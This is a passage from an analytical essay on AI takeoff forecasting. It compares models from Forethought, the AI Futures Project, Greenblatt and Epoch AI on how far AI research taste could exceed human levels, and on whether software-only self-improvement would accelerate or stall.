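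Other comparisons point to faster gains. People whose brains are 12% larger score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. Extrapolating to a tenfold increase in training computation gives a gain of 2 to 6 standard deviations, depending on how computation grows with brain size. The progress of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, suggests 2 to 4. Greenblatt gives these estimates less weight because the brain comparison is indirect and AI systems have usually crossed the human range more slowly.

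None of these comparisons measures research taste. Exams and contests have known answers that developers can train on, but choosing experiments doesn't, so the rate for taste could be lower. It could also be higher if taste depends on deep understanding that small models lack.

### From efficiency to taste

Neither Forethought nor Greenblatt has published the next step, which is to apply the exchange rate to the whole distance to effective limits. If one jump multiplies taste by 3.25, as in Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey, and takes two orders of magnitude, then n orders multiply it as follows:

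gain in taste = 3.25^(n/2)

Efficiency gains of six orders of magnitude would make taste about 34 times as good, 11 would make it 650 times as good, and 16 would make it 12,000 times as good. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a thousandfold improvement over the top humans at the limits of intelligence. That would take about 12 orders of magnitude, slightly more than the middle of Forethought's range, so their figure is compatible with Forethought's list of inefficiencies, although they did not derive it from such a list.

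The gain in research taste depends on the starting point. Forethought starts from an AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies working at 30 times human speed. It considers this AI less capable than a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), in which every copy matches the best human. If going from a typical researcher to the best one takes two orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, 4 to 14 remain after the SAR. Taste then improves by a factor of about 11 at the low end, 200 in the middle and 3,800 at the high end. However, Forethought elsewhere in the paper describes its starting point as AIs that match top human experts in all parts of AI research, in which case the two orders of magnitude would not be subtracted.

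At 16 orders of magnitude, Greenblatt's way of dividing the gains also leads to an absurd result. The company could run 43 million times as many copies on the same chips, each thinking 36 times as fast. Forethought assumes that its first AI researcher needs about as much computation as a brain, or 10¹⁵ operations for each second of human thought. After 16 orders, a researcher far better than the first would need only about 650,000 operations for each second of human thought, which a home computer from around 1980 could do in a second or two. Forethought says that nobody will ever get a basic calculator to perform like a top expert.

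So a company near the limits could not keep using so much of its efficiency gains to run copies faster and on less compute. It would also have little reason to, since millions of times more researchers would share the same experiment compute. It could instead put more of the gains into judgement, which would improve taste by more than the formula suggests. But if the 16 orders of magnitude include gains from running copies on less compute, the true distance to the limits is shorter.

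### The taste slope

The AI Futures Project's model converts effective compute directly into research taste. Its taste slope is the number of standard deviations of human research taste that AIs gain with each step in effective compute. There is no long record of AI research taste, so the modellers estimated the slope from how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on various other measures.

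At the model's median settings, each doubling of effective compute produces 0.248 doublings of research taste. Taste therefore grows roughly as the fourth root of effective compute, and a 16-fold increase in effective compute makes taste about twice as good. Since an improvement of 3.1 standard deviations multiplies taste by 3.7 in the model, each tenfold increase in effective compute improves taste by about 1.35 standard deviations.

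| Conversion | Gain from 6 orders | Gain from 11 orders | Gain from 16 orders | Orders needed for 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump for every two orders (Forethought's use of Greenblatt's estimate) | 34 times | 650 times | 12,000 times | 12 |
| One jump for every two and a half orders (Greenblatt's own figures) | 17 times | 180 times | 1,900 times | 15 |
| 1.35 standard deviations per order (AI Futures Project) | 31 times | 530 times | 9,300 times | 12 |

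The first and last rows nearly agree, but they are not independent. Both rates come from how fast AIs crossed the human range on other tasks, and both values for a jump come from the same small group of forecasters. Lifland also commented on a draft of Greenblatt's essay. Most importantly, both conversions assume that taste keeps growing at the same rate far beyond the human range.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested research taste itself, so their results allow a rough check. From GPT-4 in June 2023 to Opus 5.5 in September 2026, the compute multiplier rose 77-fold and the performance multiplier rose about fivefold. If effective compute grew tenfold a year over that period, the slope is 0.58 for the compute multiplier and 0.22 for the performance multiplier. The 0.22 figure is close to the AI Futures Project's value.

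Over 11 orders of magnitude, a slope of 0.22 makes taste 260 times as good, and a slope of 0.58 makes it 2.4 million times as good. Of the two measures, the compute multiplier is closer to Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of research taste, so the higher slope deserves some weight. But much of the 77-fold rise happened in nine months on eight short tasks, which is a poor basis for predicting ten years' worth of progress.

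Forethought's modellers have also noticed how much their results depend on this rate. One of them calculated that, at their model's median settings, a tenfold increase in effective compute makes researchers progress 4 times as fast. Combining Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey with Greenblatt's estimate gave a factor of only 2.2. These figures cover all research skills, not only taste. Over 11 orders of magnitude of effective compute, a factor of 4 compounds to about 4 million, and a factor of 2.2 to less than 6,000.

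The modeller took this as a sign that Forethought may have given better judgement too much weight. But combined with the model's other assumptions, the lower figure of 2.2 implied that a company would gain more by running twice as many copies of its current AI than by training a better one with twice the effective compute. The modeller thought this was probably wrong, which would mean that 2.2 is too low.

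### If each order of magnitude brings less

Greenblatt sees no sign of diminishing returns among human AI researchers, since the best seem to get much more out of experiments than the median does. The AI Futures Project's 12-person survey also found almost no flattening near the top. Greenblatt still thinks it plausible that returns fall sharply just beyond the human range. The AI Futures Project's full model also slows the growth of taste at high levels.

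Even a gradual slowdown makes a large difference over so many orders of magnitude. In the table below, the first order of magnitude always multiplies taste by 1.8, the square root of 3.25. In the second and third rows, each further order of magnitude adds 5% or 10% less to the logarithm of taste than the one before. The last row uses a different estimate of Greenblatt's, in which effective compute improves an AI's rank among professionals.

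| Assumption | Gain from 6 orders | Gain from 11 orders | Gain from 16 orders | Gain if efficiency had no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every order adds the same | 34 times | 650 times | 12,000 times | Unlimited |
| Each order adds 5% less than the last | 23 times | 160 times | 730 times | 130,000 times |
| Each order adds 10% less than the last | 16 times | 57 times | 120 times | 360 times |
| Each order improves rank twentyfold | 4.5 times | 10 times | 20 times | Unlimited |

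If each order of magnitude of software efficiency adds 10% less to research taste than the last, AIs can never become 1,000 times better than the best human at choosing experiments. If each adds 5% less, they could, but only after about 17 orders of magnitude, slightly more than the top of Forethought's range. Tests within the human range could hardly detect a decline this slow, because a jump covers only about two orders of magnitude. The gain per order would fall by about a tenth over that span, and the surveys of researchers are much too imprecise to show this.

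In the rank version of Greenblatt's estimate, a tenfold increase in effective compute might take an AI from the 1,000th best engineer to the 50th best. Once the AI is the best, the same increase is like choosing the best engineer from 20 Earths instead of one. If skill follows a bell curve, each step adds less skill than the last. The last row combines this estimate with the AI Futures Project's curve for taste and starts from the best of 1,000 researchers. An AI would need 11 orders of magnitude more effective compute to reach the level of a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and about 62 to become 1,000 times as good as the best human.

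Greenblatt thinks ranks may describe progress around the level of the top humans better than standard deviations do, but that they understate how fast progress would be beyond it. He believes, for example, that the best Go program anyone could train today with a very large budget would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. This is a good reason to expect AIs to surpass the range of possible humans. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn who won each one, while an AI researcher has to wait for costly experiments. The example therefore supports the possibility of a high ceiling more than it supports any particular rate of improvement in research taste.

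The constant-rate figures also depend on better AIs having better ideas and learning more from each result, because ranking existing ideas more accurately could supply only a small part of a thousandfold gain.

### When the multiplier loses its meaning

A researcher with 1,000 times the taste of the best human needs a thousandth as many experiments to make the same progress. This comparison only makes sense if the human could make that progress too. For discoveries that unaided humans would never make, the taste and progress multipliers are both infinite.

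Strictly speaking, it may be enormous rather than infinite. Someone with unlimited experiments could test every possible training program and would eventually run the right one. But there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-character strings in an alphabet of 100, so the number of experiments human researchers would need by this method has no practical meaning.

Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on such discoveries when they defend the progress multiplier of 1,000,000 in *AI 2027* as a loose average over fields. They don't explain how to take this average, and the result depends on the method. An ordinary average is infinite if even one field has an infinite multiplier, but an average based on time stays finite. Suppose that unaided humans would need 1,000 times as long for some of the AIs' work, and that the AIs spend no appreciable time on the rest. If each kind of work makes up half of all progress, the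 AIs need half as long as they would if all the work were of the first kind, so the combined multiplier is only 2,000. It would reach a million only if 99.9% of progress came from work with an infinite multiplier.

So the defence makes a very large number reasonable, but it gives no reason to prefer a million to ten thousand or a billion. It also can't support a high ceiling on taste, because it assumes that AIs will make discoveries beyond human reach. That assumption is plausible, but it needs its own argument.

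Effective compute can become meaningless in the same way. Forethought thinks that progress much faster than its model predicts would most likely come from a new paradigm, without a large increase in effective compute. One reader found this confusing, since any gain in ability should count as a gain in effective compute, perhaps an infinite one. A Forethought modeller answered that the gain might exceed ten orders of magnitude when measured against the old paradigm but be much smaller when measured against the new one. The 6 to 16 orders of magnitude therefore depend on which methods are used for comparison.

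Researchers can avoid infinite numbers by comparing each AI with the one before it instead of with people. Jaffe and Sherburn already do this when they compare their newest models with Opus 5. If an AI has ten successors, and each needs half as many experiments as the AI before it on problems both can solve, the tenth has 1,024 times the taste of the original. Each comparison is meaningful even if no person could follow the later work. But the problems change along the way, so the product no longer measures how many experiments a human would need.

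The smaller estimates of the ceiling can still be read literally. If AIs reach 34 times the taste of the best human, there will probably be many problems on which a person could make the same progress by running 34 times as many experiments. The estimate of 12,000 times is harder to read this way, because there may be very few problems on which a person could match such an AI by running 12,000 times as many experiments. It is easier to interpret as eight jumps in a row, each as large as the difference researchers see between their median colleague and their best one.

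## Would self-improvement approach the ceiling or stall below it?

Converting efficiency into taste shows how good an AI researcher would be after a given gain in software, but not whether anyone would achieve that gain. As AI systems take over research, each generation is better at it than the last but faces harder problems, because its predecessors have already found the easier improvements. Progress speeds up if ability grows faster than difficulty and slows down if it grows more slowly.

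Forecasters describe this race with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose a company has done 10 years' worth of research. Doubling the total takes another 10 years' worth, and doubling it again takes 20. If r is 2, the first doubling of effort makes software four times as good, which is equivalent to having four times as many AI researchers. The second doubling requires twice as much research, so they finish it in half the time. If r is 0.5, software becomes only 1.4 times as good, and the second doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the first. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays the same.

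Software keeps improving even when r is below 1, but each doubling takes longer than the last, until the next one would take decades. Progress can therefore effectively stall far below the ceiling.

### Nineteen years of human work in four months

For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long human researchers would need to get from a SAR to a SIAR without AI help or more chips. They assume that the field will have done about 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 rate, by the time an AI matches a company's median researcher. They guess that humans would need 5 more years to build a SAR. One median-to-top jump therefore multiplies cumulative effort by 1.5, from 10 years to 15. A SIAR is two jumps further on, so the total has to grow by 1.5 twice more:

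15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

The result depends almost entirely on the guess of 5 years. If the step to a SAR took 10 years, each jump would double cumulative effort, and the SIAR would take 20 × 2² − 20, or 60 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the guess is 1 to 25 years. With those two values, the formula gives 2.3 and about 390 years, almost exactly their 80% range for the result (2.3 to 380).

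They then speed up the work by the progress multiplier, which rises from 25 for the SAR to 250 for the SIAR. The 19 years of work would take nine months at a constant multiplier of 25 and four weeks at 250. If the multiplier grows by a fixed percentage with each year's worth of work, the work takes 0.3 years, which is also the median in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. The simulation's 80% range is two weeks to 56 years.

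Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave median estimates of 11.5 years for humans to do the work alone and one year for the AIs to do it. They expected less work than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, but thought the AIs would take more than three times as long. Their answers imply an average multiplier of about 11.5, less than half the 25 that Kokotajlo and Lifland give the SAR at the start.

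The step from SIAR to superintelligence is larger, because a superintelligence has to excel at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat it as one and a half times the step from SAR to SIAR. With every input at its median, the formula gives 80 years of human work, and their simulation, which draws the inputs from wide ranges, gives a median of 95. The multiplier rises from 250 to 2,000 during this step, so the 95 years of work take about two months. The 80% range for the human work is 2.4 years to a million years. They think a million is probably too high, but acknowledge that software progress could slow that much if the company gets no more chips.

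Their numbers also imply how quickly AI would reach the thousandfold lead in taste that they expect at the limits of intelligence. Each jump makes research 3.25 times as fast but multiplies the cumulative work by only 1.5, so each takes less than half as long as the one before. The first jump beyond the SAR would take about two months, and all six would take less than four months. In this calculation, AI would reach any ceiling, however high, because nothing slows its progress. But Kokotajlo and Lifland expect r to fall as AI nears the limits of intelligence. They estimate that r starts at about 4, based on a fivefold gain in all research skills. The same method gives 2.9 for taste alone.

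### Speeding up for a sixth of the way

Forethought includes a slowdown from the start. Its model measures software by how many extra copies of the AI would be equally useful, and applies this rule each time software doubles:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p is the number of times research speed doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Its median is only 0.3, because researchers get in each other's way and compete for experiment compute. After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its effective limits.

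Forethought derives its starting value of r, 1.2, by adjusting an estimate from Epoch AI, which found that efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Forethought doubles this to 2.8, because better training also makes AIs more capable, and raises it to 4 to include improvements made after the initial training. It then lowers r to 3 because experiment compute no longer grows in its scenario, and to 1.7 because the easy discoveries that come with ever larger hardware are lost. Finally, it lowers r to 1.2 to account for the progress that companies will already have made by about 2030.

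Forethought's final range for the starting value of r is 0.4 to 3.6. It spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives a 58% chance that r starts above 1. But the median of 1.2 is very close to 1, and would have fallen below it if any of the three downward adjustments had been somewhat larger.

At the median, the effective limits are 11 years of AI progress away. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and assumes that software has been doubling every three months. A year of AI progress therefore equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings, and the limits are 88 doublings away. (Converting 11 orders of magnitude directly gives 73, but progress slows in the same way.)

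Automation initially makes software progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes 11.4 days instead of three months. The second doubling time is the first multiplied by 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)), or 2^(−0.05), which shortens it by 3.4% to 11.0 days. By then r has fallen slightly, from 1.2 to 1.19, and the third doubling takes 10.7 days. The table continues the calculation with all inputs at their medians.

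| Doublings completed | Share of the way to the limits | r | Time for the next doubling | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.20 | 11 days | 0 |
| 15 | 17% | 1.00 | 9 days | 5 months |
| 30 | 34% | 0.79 | 12 days | 9 months |
| 44 | 50% | 0.60 | 43 days | 1.6 years |
| 59 | 67% | 0.40 | 2.8 years | 11 years |

Because r falls in a straight line from 1.2 to zero, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, however far away the limits are. By then the pace has risen by only a third. Most of the doublings happen while progress is slowing, though it remains very fast for a while. In the first year the company completes about 35 doublings, or more than four years' worth of AI progress, and over half of them come after progress starts to slow.

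After 11 years the company is two thirds of the way to the limits and has practically stalled. At one median-to-top jump for every two orders of magnitude, its AIs would be well beyond a SIAR, with about 75 times the taste they started with, compared with 650 times at the limits. A higher r would take them further. If r started at 3.6, progress would keep accelerating for 72% of the way to the limits.

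When Forethought draws all the inputs at random, it finds a 57% chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year and an 18% chance of at least ten. It finds a 41% chance of three years' progress in four months. Forethought also estimates a roughly 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the median in *AI 2027*.

The result depends heavily on how r declines, and there is hardly any evidence about how it would. If r stayed at 1.2 throughout, each doubling would take 3.4% less time than the last, and the company would complete all 88 in under eleven months. A starting r of 1.2 can therefore lead either to the ceiling within a year or to a stall two thirds of the way there. Forethought warns that its straight line "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of the limits, or they might collapse much earlier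 because further gains need enormous experiments.

### The taste-only singularity

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model separates taste from the other sources of progress, so it can estimate the chance of a taste-only singularity. In this scenario, better taste, without better coding or more chips, makes each doubling of the progress multiplier come faster than the last.

At the model's median taste slope, each doubling of software efficiency improves taste by 19%, but the next doubling takes 24% more research effort. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes about 5% longer than the one before. Doubling the taste multiplier requires four efficiency doublings, so each doubling of the multiplier takes about 20% longer than the one before. The corresponding r is 0.79.

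The settings are uncertain enough that progress accelerates in 38% of the simulations. In *AI 2027*, each doubling of the multiplier took about 70% as long as the one before, and progress accelerates at least that quickly in 17% of the new simulations.

The new forecast is slower mainly because the forecasters changed how they estimate the speed at which taste improves. For *AI 2027*, they inferred r from their guess about how long humans would need to build a SAR. The new model instead uses the taste slope, which is based on AIs' actual progress on other tasks and is better evidence than one guess about research time. Their estimate of the gap between top and median researchers hardly changed, and they assume that ideas get harder to find fairly slowly, so neither can explain the slower forecast.

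AI could keep improving for years even if the median has no taste-only singularity. Suppose the first doubling of taste after the SAR takes three months and each later one takes 20% longer. Ten doublings, enough for a thousandfold improvement, would then take about six and a half years. This calculation leaves out the full model's limits on taste, which would slow the later doublings. It also leaves out growth in computing power, which can keep AI improving quickly even when better taste alone would not be enough.

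In August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed the model to include the time needed to train a new AI before a company can benefit from better software, which makes very fast progress less likely. Lifland also raised two of his estimates in response to early results from P-Zero Research's test of research taste, which makes such progress more likely. The table leaves out training time and shows roughly how the new estimates change the result of the December formula if ideas get harder to find at the same rate as before.

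| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top researcher's taste, relative to the median | Change in time from one doubling of the multiplier to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 times | 7% longer |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 times | 11% shorter |

Three forecasters who work together and use the same model therefore disagree about whether progress would speed up or slow down. The differences between their estimates are small compared with the uncertainty in each one. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published a further update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, but an earlier start would not by itself show how far the explosion would go.

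The three models compare as follows.

| Model | How the forecasters estimate progress | Starting r | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Guess how long humans would need, then divide by the multiplier | About 4 | SAR to SIAR in 0.3 years |
| Forethought, August 2025 | Extrapolate how much software improved as research effort grew | 1.2 | 60% chance of over three years' progress in one year |
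| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Extrapolate how quickly taste improves with effective compute | 0.79 for taste alone | Acceleration from taste alone in 38% of simulations |

The values of r measure different things (research productivity, equivalent copies and taste), so their sizes are not directly comparable. In each case, though, 1 is the threshold between speeding up and slowing down. The estimates fall on both sides of 1, and the two later ones are much closer to 1 than the first.

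### Would experiments run short?

A company with millions of AI researchers and a fixed number of chips could have far more ideas than it could test. In an informal poll cited by Kokotajlo and Lifland, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power. The median answer was 60% of their current speed, and answers ranged from 20% to 100%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because researchers at leading companies depend more on computing power. Without this adjustment, copies of the researchers working 30 times as fast on the same chips would speed up progress by a factor of about 14 instead of 7 or 8.

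The six researchers also said that ten times as much computing power would make them only 1.18 times as fast. The median answer in a separate Twitter poll of 185 people was also small, between 1.2 and 2 times. If research speed followed a simple power law, someone who kept 60% of their speed with a tenth of the compute would be 1.67 times as fast with ten times as much. The researchers' answer of 1.18 is lower, which suggests that compute and labour each become less useful when the other is scarce. If so, adding AI researchers without adding chips would also help less. But six people's guesses are weak evidence, and nobody asked them about a millionfold increase in labour.

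The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Forethought assumes an elasticity of 1. In its model, 100 times as much labour counts as 10 times as much research input, 10,000 times as much counts as 100 times, and there is no upper limit. The AI Futures Project assumes a slightly lower value, so even infinite coding labour could speed up research only by a limited amount with the same chips. Its 90% range for that maximum speedup is 2 to 201 times.

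It is still unclear from AI companies' data how easily labour can replace compute. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity from a decade of staffing and computing power at four leading companies. In their basic analysis, labour could easily replace compute. When they assumed that experiments must grow with the largest models, it could hardly replace compute at all. Both analyses used the same few companies, so the answer depends mostly on how large a useful experiment has to be.

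The answer also depends on where research taste enters the equation. The AI Futures Project calculates how many experiments a company can run, then multiplies that number by taste. A chip shortage limits the number of experiments, but better taste can always make each one more valuable. Forethought instead converts better judgement into an equivalent number of extra researchers, who face the same chip shortage. The first approach fits the definition of taste better, since taste is progress per experiment. But it cannot be right at every level of taste, because some questions can be settled only by a large run.

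Forethought gives one reason to think the shortage of computing power may be less severe than it looks. The most important experiments use about as much computing power as training a leading model. Companies have had far more computing power each year, but leading models have grown too, so companies can't run more of these experiments than before. Software has still improved quickly. This is a fair point about the largest experiments, but companies have been able to run many more small ones, and most ideas start there.

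### Erdil and Barnett's tenfold limit

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued for a much earlier stall. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Erdil and Barnett think r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for experiment compute and data. If r starts above 1, they expect it to fall below 1 soon, so a software-only intelligence explosion would make software less than 10 times as efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that these bottlenecks matter but think r will stay well above 1. They argue that most estimates of r don't account enough for entirely new abilities.

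Erdil and Barnett are closer to Forethought on when the acceleration ends than the headline figures suggest. If software is 11 orders of magnitude from its limits and r falls linearly, progress stops accelerating within the first order of magnitude when r starts at 1.1 or less. At Forethought's median of 1.2, the acceleration stops after 1.8 orders of magnitude. They disagree mainly about what happens after that, with Forethought expecting several more orders of magnitude at a high but falling speed, while Erdil and Barnett expect the total gain to stay below one order of magnitude.

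### A cap of 10,000 or a trillion

Even with plenty of experiments, AIs could run out of improvements to find. Epoch AI's GATE model caps software improvement at 10,000-fold, while Davidson's earlier model caps it at a trillionfold. Suppose the first SAR arrives in 2028, software has become four times as efficient each year since 2025, and taste improves by one jump for every two orders of magnitude of software progress. Software would already be 64 times as efficient by 2028, so under GATE's cap it could improve only about 160-fold more. The SAR's taste would then become between three and four times as good, and it would never become a SIAR. Under the trillionfold cap, its taste could become about 400 times as good.

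The lower cap looks too pessimistic. Gundlach and colleagues attributed a 3,360-fold gain to the improvements they studied between 2012 and 2023. If software could improve only another 10,000-fold from 2025, the field would already have covered nearly half the distance, on a logarithmic scale, from the methods of 2012 to the best software possible. That could be true, but nothing about today's networks suggests it, and people learn from far fewer examples than these networks do.

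The cap is also not a central finding of GATE, which mainly models how automation spreads through the economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that its makers do not claim to predict well what happens near or after full automation. In GATE, more efficient software does not directly produce more research, because research depends on how much people invest in it. This removes much of the feedback that could produce an intelligence explosion, regardless of where the cap is set.

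### Is the feedback already self-sustaining?

AI already helps companies build better AI, but progress may not speed up on its own. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Even full automation of research does not guarantee this, because if r is below 1, each improvement could still take longer than the last.

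Nobody can directly observe whether self-improvement would approach the ceiling or stall below it, because AI companies keep hiring people and buying chips, which also speed up progress. A direct test would hold staff and chips constant for a year or more, and no leading company is likely to agree to that.

Estimates of how much AI currently helps also vary widely. In August, Kokotajlo thought that AI made coding at leading companies about twice as fast. Anthropic's employees had estimated about four times as fast in an internal survey. A METR study found a gain of 4% to 20%, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected a lot of help from AI were less likely to take part. Even a reliable figure for coding would not show how much AI speeds up research as a whole.

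Two of the economists who wrote the paper with Cunningham's team summarised its lessons for METR (2026). They consider the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the feedback. An acceleration could stall because of shortages of data, experiments, or compute for training or running AIs, or because the AIs' new abilities turn out to be useful only for research. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also call their estimates "very loose", so the paper does not establish whether current feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

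Thomas Kwa's timelines model, which METR published in February 2026, reduces the AI Futures Project's 33 parameters to 8 and leaves out superhuman research taste. Its AIs approach full automation of research but never reach it, and the remaining human tasks limit overall progress. Progress can't become faster than exponential unless the supply of labour or chips also grows that fast. Even so, automation of AI research passes 99% in about 2032 in the median simulation.

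Kwa's result depends heavily on continued growth in chips, which contributes more to research output in his simulations than growth in labour does. It is therefore weak evidence about a company that has to rely on software alone. It does show that an AI could reach the SAR level without a self-sustaining acceleration. Kwa says his model is about when superhuman researchers arrive, not how far they progress afterwards.

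### What more and better chips would add

If software progress stalled, a company could still use more chips to train a larger AI, run more copies of it, and run more experiments.

In Forethought's equations, doing ten times as many experiments with ten times as many AI researchers makes software progress about four times as fast. Once software is two thirds of the way to its limits, this would shorten the next doubling from 2.8 years to 8 months in the median case, but each later doubling would still take around 40% longer than the last. After four more doublings, the next would again take almost three years. Near the limits, more chips would therefore help mainly by letting the company train larger AI.

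How much larger depends partly on how quickly companies can get chips. Kwa assumes that computing power for AI development grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and about twofold in 2030, with growth slowing to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. From 2030 to 2040, computing power would grow about 550-fold. If every hundredfold increase brings one median-to-top jump in research taste, that would make an AI's taste about five times as good. Without further progress in software, a decade of buying chips would therefore not quite take a SAR to the level of a SIAR.

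AI researchers could also design better chips. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 that conventional microprocessors could become about 200 times more energy-efficient before reaching physical limits. Adding more chips would eventually require far more electricity. If a company's chips used 3 gigawatts, 1,000 times as many would use 3,000 gigawatts, nearly as much as all the world's power stations now produce on average. With 200 times the efficiency and 1,000 times the power, the company would have 200,000 times as much computing power, a gain of a little over five orders of magnitude. This would make research taste about 23 times as good, which is twice a SIAR's lead over the best human. Radically different kinds of chip, or far more electricity, would raise the figure.

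These gains would arrive much more slowly than gains in software. A company can use a better training method in its next run, but a new chip factory usually takes two to four years to build, and so do many power stations. AIs could shorten this by designing the factories and directing the robots that build them, although existing factories would have to make the first robots.

The AI Futures Project leaves automated chip design and production out of its model, and its forecasters correct for this by judgement. The model gives a 43% chance that superintelligence arrives within three years of the full automation of coding. Lifland raised this to 60%, largely to account for chips and the wider economy. Halstead thinks including them would make a delay of more than five years quite unlikely. Kokotajlo adds that if full automation comes late, companies will have far more computing power by then,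 so the AIs may improve faster once they start.
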